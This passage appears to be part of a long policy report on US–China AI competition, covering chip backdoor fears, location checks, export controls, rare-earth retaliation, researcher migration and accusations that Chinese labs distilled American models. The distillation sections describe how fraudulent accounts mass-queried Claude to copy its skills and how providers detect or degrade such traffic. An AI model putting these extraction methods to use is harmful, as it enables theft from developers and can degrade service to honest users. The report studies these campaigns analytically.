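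Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that such features would help hackers. The denial is more credible because a proven backdoor could ruin Nvidia's sales around the world. But Nvidia would have the same reason to deny a backdoor it had been forced to install, so the denial could not end the dispute.

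Chinese officials then pressured the buyers. They summoned Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu and asked them why they needed Nvidia's chips when domestic ones were available, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes official notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In September, the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

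Officials' stronger warnings about government work fit a fear of spying. Their question about domestic suppliers points to industrial policy, since China had been trying to replace American chips for years. If officials had been convinced that the H20 contained a backdoor, they would probably have banned it outright, but Reuters' sources said companies had received no order to stop buying it. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that some had been told to suspend purchases.

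China's dependence on American chips was a security problem even if the chips had no backdoor. Washington had stopped H20 sales in April with an administrative decision and restarted them three months later. Such a decision could stop a company from getting more chips, though it could not switch off those already in China. No technical inspection would remove the risk of another halt.

### How a location check can look like spying

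The most promising way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it is not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network also causes delays.

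CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends this method over the alternatives, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks the method would be affordable, give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also thinks the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. American officials need a tool like this. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls has so few resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible.

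A Chinese buyer may distrust the same system because the chip must contain a key that the buyer cannot read and software that responds to a foreign server. The buyer could detect a chip that was copying whole files by measuring how much data leaves the building. It is much harder to rule out that an incoming message could make the chip slow down or stop. The H20 was legal to sell in China, so a location check would only have confirmed that the chip was where it was allowed to be, and a suspicious official might wonder what else the connection was for.

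Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to answer this concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Fund calls this an explicit ban, but the quoted words only mean that the law does not require such features. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill prohibited features that disable a chip without due process and put off more invasive measures, such as throttling a chip's performance, until after a feasibility study. These limits may reassure an American customer, but for Beijing, due process means a decision made by Americans, and the postponed measures may return.

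CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would help address the worry that Nvidia might hide bad results from the US government, but it would not reassure a foreign buyer who distrusts that government.

Physical inspections have a similar problem. Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department could choose audits at the customer's site instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move the chips, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. But an American inspector who can arrive unannounced at a foreign data centre is in a good position to spy on it. Even paperwork can cause alarm. In August 2025, Chinese officials raised the fear,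 among other things, that forms for the American government's review of H20 sales would expose information about Chinese companies' clients.

### Unsold chips and a stricter bill

After a summit with President Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, and his administration eased its licensing policy in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the United States approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. China then restricted imports. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping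 these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Reuters attributes Beijing's limits to its wish to depend less on American technology. Letting in a few tens of thousands of chips fits that explanation better than a belief that every chip was a spying device. The chips' route may still have added to suspicion. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the deal involved importing them into the United States, with a 25% tariff, before sending them to China. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with them there, but a Chinese official who remembered the photograph of the Cisco box would have noticed that they passed through the United States.

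Congress continued to pursue location checks after the Chinese summons, though there is little sign that the summons was the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributes the bill's new urgency to a criminal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence law.

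That month, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could build the tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said the company never put its view in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Being able to build a tracker does not contradict Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a hidden one, but it makes the Chinese regulator's original suspicion seem less far-fetched.

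Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until the licence was verified. If it passed, American law would require a control much like the one Nvidia said its chips should never have.

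## Disputes over chips, copied models and trade secrets

Before Congress considered tracking exported chips, Washington had tried to keep the best ones out of China. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. It said China was using such chips to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses and build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

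The rule threatened the target country's economic growth as well as its army, because military and civilian AI run on the same chips. Unlike a ban on weapons parts, it could give a rival a permanent lead in a general-purpose technology.

Each version of the controls left something Nvidia could still sell. The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia offered China the A800, which calculated as fast as the banned A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange speed and set limits on calculating power, which stopped sales of the A800 and a stronger chip, the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 companies to its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence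 to buy American technology.

The policy then loosened. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The rule in the Federal Register required buyers to use the chips for non-military purposes and screen remote users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment. By the Commerce Department's measure, an H200 has about three times the computing power of the A100, which the department banned on military grounds in 2022. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the military argument had been the real one, though American officials could answer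 that the best chips had improved even more since then.

### China's chip fund and its limits on metals

China's main state fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Beijing set up the fund eight years before the American controls, so the controls did not start China's drive for self-reliance, though they may have expanded it.

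China also responded by limiting exports of materials that foreign factories need. It is the main producer of gallium and germanium, which go into chips and sensors, and of graphite for batteries. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles.

| What came first | China's measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands, under American pressure, restricts exports of chip-making machines | 3 July: licences for gallium and germanium |
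| 17 October 2023: the United States tightens its chip controls | 20 October: wider licensing for graphite |
| 2 December 2024: the United States restricts memory chips and blacklists 140 companies | 3 December: a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony |
| 2 April 2025: President Trump announces tariffs on most imports | 4 April: licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: the United States extends its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | 9 October: licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

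The dates are strong evidence that the rules were retaliation. Beijing must have had at least some of them ready, because no ministry could draft such rules in a day or two. Only some of the triggers concerned AI. The April 2025 limits, which soon left carmakers short of magnets, were a response to a tariff.

The clearest public example of one side reading a response as hostility came in autumn 2025. Washington claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. In October, Beijing borrowed the idea and claimed authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump wrote that China was "becoming very hostile", called the move surprising because relations had been good, and threatened an extra 100% tariff. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington had imposed a series of new restrictions since the two governments' September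 talks.

But on 30 October Trump and President Xi met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its latest rule for a year. This fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, because each side had shown that it could do serious economic damage and neither had reassured the other about its intentions.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting them in a Malaysian data centre, sending its data over the internet and collecting the finished model. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Chinese companies could still get around the controls by renting chips from a foreign owner.

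On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to large rentals of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of about that power, and training would have taken nearly three times as long with 760.

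Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it fears chips will be diverted, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls, and did not cite any new Chinese weapon or model. Congress had wanted such a rule for some time. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, meant to close the same gap, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The rule looks more like a late fix to the 2022 policy than a reaction to something China had just done. But BIS announced it only days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, which probably made it look unfriendly.

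Besides the Chip Security Act and its location checks, Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Stealing an American model is a way to benefit from American chips without renting or buying any.

### How distillation works

A developer who wants to improve a model by distillation, or training on another model's outputs, typically does the following:

1. It collects questions or tasks that need a particular skill, such as programming.
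2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out bad answers. With computer code, it can run each program to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, by adjusting the student's internal numbers until the teacher's answers become the ones it is most likely to produce.
5. It tests the student on new questions and collects more examples where the student is weak.

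The teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts, so the student learns by trial and error. A small set of examples can be enough to improve a skill. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

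Distillation cannot reproduce everything the original model can do, and the developer still needs chips to train the new one. The technique is also normal, and American companies distil their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, OpenAI said the attempts were continuing, "including through new, obfuscated methods" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

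Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

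Anthropic says it used details of the requests it received to trace them to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It says it also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but they are more specific than a general complaint about copying.

The numbers don't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and 150,000 exchanges would be tiny by comparison. But it used only about 800,000 examples in a late stage of training R1, where 150,000 good ones would matter a great deal. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering,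 algorithms and data.

The US government first responded with a memo on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He told government departments to share intelligence with American developers but announced no penalties. The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the Act would create a public list of those responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them.

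The accusations became much more detailed in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. That doesn't mean the government directed them, and the official Chinese documents that Reuters read encourage distillation without telling companies to copy American models.

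Some of the agencies' details cannot be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not in the period the agencies give. The agencies have better support for calling DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, since DeepSeek's own report on V3 says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

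American officials also have a military reason to worry. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This evidence comes from the researchers' own documents rather than from an American company with a commercial interest. It shows what the researchers were trying to develop, but not that any of it reached a weapon.

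### What the laboratories and Beijing answered

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, since AI-written text is now common online, and a model trained on such text can come to resemble another without anyone intending to copy it. The explanation does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

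On 22 July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop its new Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply and reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless".

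Xian's dates leave out 9 to 12 June, when Fable 5 was available before the American export order. Even with those days included, there was too little time to train all of K3 on Fable's outputs, so the reply does rebut the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot used the outputs in the last stage of training, which takes far less time and can still improve skills such as coding. The September advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3, without publishing the evidence.

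Chinese officials and state media treated the accusations as a pretext. In *US Politicians' Hype About Kimi K3 Distilling Fable Is Very Amateurish*, a commentary in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (2026) says that complaining of stolen intellectual property and then imposing sanctions is a familiar American routine. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions within hours of Kratsios's post. Hu also points to Moonshot's published technical report, which describes new ways to make training more efficient. The report is good evidence that Moonshot's engineers are inventive, but it does not rule out that they trained the model partly on another model's answers.

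China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance and called the September advisory a smear. The ministry did not address any of the claims about particular companies (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Officials had been a little more flexible in private. Reuters reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice and made no firm commitment, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft.

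### Telling copying from ordinary use

A company can learn almost nothing from a single request about why someone sent it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any office worker might write. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

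The number of requests alone is weak evidence that a company is training its model on another model's answers. The 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba come to fewer than 1,200 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A research group that tests Claude on thousands of standard questions also sends repetitive requests. Some employees of Chinese laboratories use American models as tools, and the September advisory mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. That may break Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but it is different from training a model on Claude's answers.

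The law on distillation is also unclear. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so a company that does it may be breaking a contract. The experts in Shen's article point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. American companies' own treatment of intellectual property also weakens their complaints. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

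One remedy could deepen distrust. The American agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen answers are less useful. A company that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers without telling them. Foreign buyers who already fear hidden functions in American chips would have a similar reason to distrust American models.

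### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Prosecutors have an easier task when someone copies files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in California as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a specialised network card, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

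While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a Shanghai government talent recruitment programme and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

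A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

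The verdict is stronger evidence than any of the distillation claims, because the defence could challenge the documents and witnesses in court. But it concerns one man's actions and intentions. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Beijing had sent him, and his applications suggest that he was offering his services in the hope of getting rich. The chip controls did not provoke the theft, since the first uploads came five months before them. For American officials, the case supports the view that some Chinese competition rests on theft rather than a misunderstanding, but it is a poor basis for suspecting Chinese engineers who had nothing to do with it.

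### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls say the restrictions pushed China to build its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had lost sales because of the controls, so Huang had a business reason to criticize them, and the company's smaller share does not prove that Chinese chips are good.

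The most famous Chinese success since the controls is also weaker evidence than it seems that the controls backfired. In August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone containing an advanced chip from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, but analysts had found an SMIC chip of the same generation in July 2022, before the controls. Naura, the largest Chinese supplier of chip-making machines, doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, as the backfire argument predicts. However, its revenue had grown by about 52% in 2022, mostly before the controls, and grew by 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Growth did not speed up after the controls, though they may have kept demand high.

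Beijing's response when Washington relaxed its restrictions provides better evidence. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that it helped prompt them to discourage purchases of the H20. The Chinese regulator also said it feared the chip might have a backdoor. A year later Beijing was keeping out most of the H200s that Washington had approved for sale to China. Beijing's willingness to turn down better chips to protect its own industry shows that self-reliance has become firm policy, and years of American restrictions probably helped persuade it to adopt that policy.

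The evidence suggests, though, that the chip controls slowed Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. DeepSeek's success soon afterwards is consistent with his statement, because it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Domestic chips could not fill the gap. In June 2025 the head of BIS estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts thought Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s in 2024.

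The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the newest evidence of delay. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with the company say it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

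These are anonymous accounts, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off that has not happened. A developer might also exaggerate its difficulties to persuade Beijing to let more H200s in. The Z.ai delay is more informative because the company has already missed its date. It suggests that distillation mattered more to Z.ai than the foreign ministry's talk of self-reliance implies. It also supports Anthropic's argument that people have underestimated the effect of the chip controls because copied answers made up for some of the missing computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the delay is roughly what we would expect if the argument were right.

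Chip shortages can also lead to better engineering. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and it says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, greater efficiency will partly make up for the computing power lost to the controls.

The two sides of this debate are partly measuring different things. The controls seem to have slowed China's model developers while giving its chipmakers a protected market and a determined sponsor. The delay is useful to Washington now, but it will shrink if Huawei and SMIC learn to make good chips in large numbers. Trust has already suffered. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the campaign against distillation as a sign of "deeper U.S. unease over China's AI advances", and gives little weight to the possibility that some of the copying was real.

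## Competition for researchers and distrust between companies

Researchers who change jobs can take valuable knowledge to a rival without copying files, because much of what the rival wants to know is which methods work and which have already failed. Linwei Ding, by contrast, had to copy files to take the chip secrets that a jury convicted him of stealing from Google. Governments and companies both try to keep researchers with such knowledge away from rivals, and sometimes drive them out by doing so.

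### Where AI researchers train and work

Most counts of leading AI researchers cover those who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's main academic conferences, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in 2019, 29% of these researchers came from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022, the share working at American institutions had fallen to 42%, and the share at Chinese ones had risen to 28%.

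China's share of authors rose to nearly half in 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by *The Economist* that put the share at half in 2025, so most of the increase had come by 2022. These counts cover only published research, and the leading American companies now keep much of their best work secret.

The United States still depends heavily on Chinese researchers. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there six years later, 10 had gone to China and 3 were in other countries. Even a few departures can matter a great deal, since one of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin,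 who founded Moonshot.

Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Fortune (2026) adds that more still enter than leave. The figures cover all nationalities, and in 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new visas for many skilled workers. Suspicion of China therefore explains at most part of the fall.

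China also needs American training less than it used to. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, so stricter American visa rules could not have kept them from working at DeepSeek.

### The China Initiative and the scientists who left

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It ended up mostly investigating university scientists who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. Prosecutors charged about two dozen of the roughly 150 academics under investigation. Federal agents arrested one of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later. Physics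 World reports that most of the court cases failed, and that the department ended the programme in early 2022, citing perceptions that it portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used publication records to estimate how many scientists left the United States for China. They searched a large database of papers for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames and used the institutions listed on the papers to locate each author. They counted an author as having moved to China if the author's first paper gave an American address and later ones gave only a Chinese address. The method cannot distinguish Chinese citizens from Americans of Chinese descent, and it misses people who changed their surname when they married.

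The published version of the study also counted moves to other countries. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, 19,955 scientists left between 2010 and 2021, and the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. Departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong grew from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

It is less clear how many of them the Initiative drove out, because departures had been rising for years. The 2022 preprint counts 77 engineers and computer scientists moving to China in 2010, 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. The number grew about 12% a year before the Initiative and 15% a year after it. Across all fields, the preprint shows departures growing slightly more slowly after 2018 than before. The published figures suggest a sharper change, but China was also offering more money and better laboratories, and the pandemic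 disrupted people's plans.

Xie and colleagues have stronger evidence that the Initiative frightened people. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. They warn that the survey probably exaggerates the damage, because people the Initiative had affected were more likely to answer. Many more people also think about leaving than leave, and 89% of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

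### How suspicion can help a rival

The most famous case is that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military projects. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a Communist and took away his security clearance. It kept him under watch for five years, then let him go to China. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called this "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

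Song-Chun Zhu, a recent case in AI, ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues describe an article, widely shared on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending him back. The article shows how some people in China saw the Initiative, but it is poor evidence of why Zhu moved, since Peking University also had a lot to offer him.

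Companies can lose people in the same way. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 but stayed in the United States. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was that he disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. (Another researcher with the same name moved from OpenAI to Tencent.)

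Broad suspicion can do more harm than good, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 1 in 500 researchers would steal secrets, and that investigations stop half of these thieves but also frighten 1 in 50 honest researchers into joining the rival. Among 10,000 researchers, the investigations would stop 10 thieves and drive about 200 honest people to the rival. They could still be worthwhile if a single thief can steal designs that took thousands of people years to produce. Nobody knows the real rates, but by looking for copied files instead of foreign ties, investigators can stop more thieves for each honest researcher they drive away.

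### China's limits on leaving

The Chinese government also worries about losing people. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would have them detained as a bargaining chip. The fear of detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

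The restrictions grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials summoned two Manus founders to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about the sale and told them they could not leave China. In April the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

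Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed such limits on officials, some academics and managers of state companies, but the focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

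*Afraid They Will All Run to America?* (Huang, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

All these reports rest on unnamed sources, but the government has also published new rules. Those issued on 1 June restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A regulation in force since 15 September lets ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security" (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*,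 2026). Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that such a ban has no fixed time limit, and that officials may keep it secret from the person if national security is at stake.

The Manus sale explains the timing better than any American weapon or spying tool does. China's limits are a response to American money and the pull of American companies, which can start the feedback loop just as a military programme can. The limits may also backfire. InternetUA's *They Fear a Leak of Technology* (2026) reports Bloomberg's view that ambitious researchers may now feel they must choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. A young engineer who expects to lose the right to travel after becoming important has a reason to leave first.

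### Meta's offers and what rivals did

American companies compete for researchers by offering them large sums of money. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few senior people had received offers that large and the offers were not simply signing bonuses. *The New York Times* reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

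Meta hired researchers from OpenAI for its new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". OpenAI raised pay, and in August it gave bonuses to about a thousand employees. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match individual offers, arguing that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. According to *Business Insider*, Google DeepMind used contracts in Britain that barred some departing staff from working for a competitor for up to a year; California does not enforce such contracts.

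This apparent arms race in pay is a poor example of the spiral model because the companies did not misread each other's intentions. Meta wanted its rivals' researchers, and the rivals knew it. The hiring also spread knowledge between companies, and at least two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta. Seven of the first 11 researchers Zuckerberg announced for the laboratory came from China, according to *The New York Times*. A stricter American policy towards Chinese scientists could therefore have deprived Meta of most of that group.

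Companies might prefer to stop competing for researchers, but the law forbids them from agreeing to do so. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and others end their agreements not to recruit each other's engineers, and in 2015 four companies paid $415 million to workers whose wages the agreements had held down.

### Trade-secret suits between American companies

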